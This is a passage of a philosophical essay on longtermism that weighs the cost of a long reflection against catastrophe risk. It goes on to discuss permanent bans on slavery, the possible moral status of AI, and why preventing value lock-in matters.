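The post's author worries that the aim of keeping options open has no natural end. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly asks when a proposed pause in AI development would end and what it would be for. It also questions whether more time to think would be enough, since people may be too unreliable to guide powerful AI safely.

One way to decide is to compare the benefit of more thinking with the risk of waiting. Suppose civilisation will last a billion years at a constant level of value. Even if 10,000 years of reflection were worth nothing in themselves, they would reduce the total value by only 0.001 per cent. A ruinous catastrophe or takeover during that time would be a much larger loss. If each year of waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an event, civilisation has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through the 10,000 years. If the yearly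 risk is one in a million, its chance of getting through rises to 99 per cent.

If deciding would end the danger, another century of reflection is worthwhile only when people expect it to improve the outcome by more than the risk it adds. That risk is about 1 per cent in the riskier case and 0.01 per cent in the safer one. Nobody could measure the benefit of a century of philosophy that precisely, but the comparison shows that reflection needn't go on for ever.

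Humanity may also be unable to make the world safe before the reflection starts. *Long reflection* raises the objection that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open constantly conflict, so history can't be divided neatly into two stages. For instance, settling other stars might make civilisation safer, but whether to settle them is one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on first.

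### Whether to rule some things out for good

People can settle some questions before others. The post's author thinks it obvious that we should shut out some things for ever, including tuberculosis and battery farming. People in the past accepted many atrocities, so keeping every option open could mean leaving atrocities among the options.

Every option belongs to somebody, and legal slavery gives owners an option by taking almost every option away from the people they own, who never consented to it. A permanent ban on slavery is therefore consistent with both the demand for consent and the aim of keeping options open. A permanent ban on Morris dancing would conflict with both, because it would take a choice away from the dancers without giving anyone else more freedom. A permanent ban on battery farming is more disputed, because people disagree about how much the interests of animals count.

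Even a permanent ban on slavery would leave open whom it protects. If AI systems have moral status, the ban might have to cover those that people make to work without pay. MacAskill lists the rights of AI among the questions we don't yet have the wisdom to answer. The founders could ban the ownership of persons forever and let later generations decide who counts as a person. But a generation that wanted slaves could then get around the ban by denying that its victims were persons.

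### Caring about lock-in in order to prevent it

Someone who takes the consent objection seriously can still have a strong reason to care about lock-in, because other people may be about to impose their values permanently. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill says that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should push for open-minded values, but it would be even better to eliminate the risk. If everyone could see that nobody would lock in their values, rivals would have less reason to race for AGI, neglect safety or use military force to stay ahead.

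Preventing lock-in affects the far future only if the results last. Suppose campaigners stop a would-be permanent dictator this century, but an equally bad one succeeds a hundred years later. The campaigners have won a century of freedom for billions of people, which is well worth doing but gives them no reason to care about the far future in particular. Their effort has longer-lasting effects if the extra century leads to better values being in place when lock-in comes, or if they establish a lasting safeguard against anyone taking permanent control. Such a safeguard would leave later generations free to choose almost everything, but it would prevent them from giving up that freedom.
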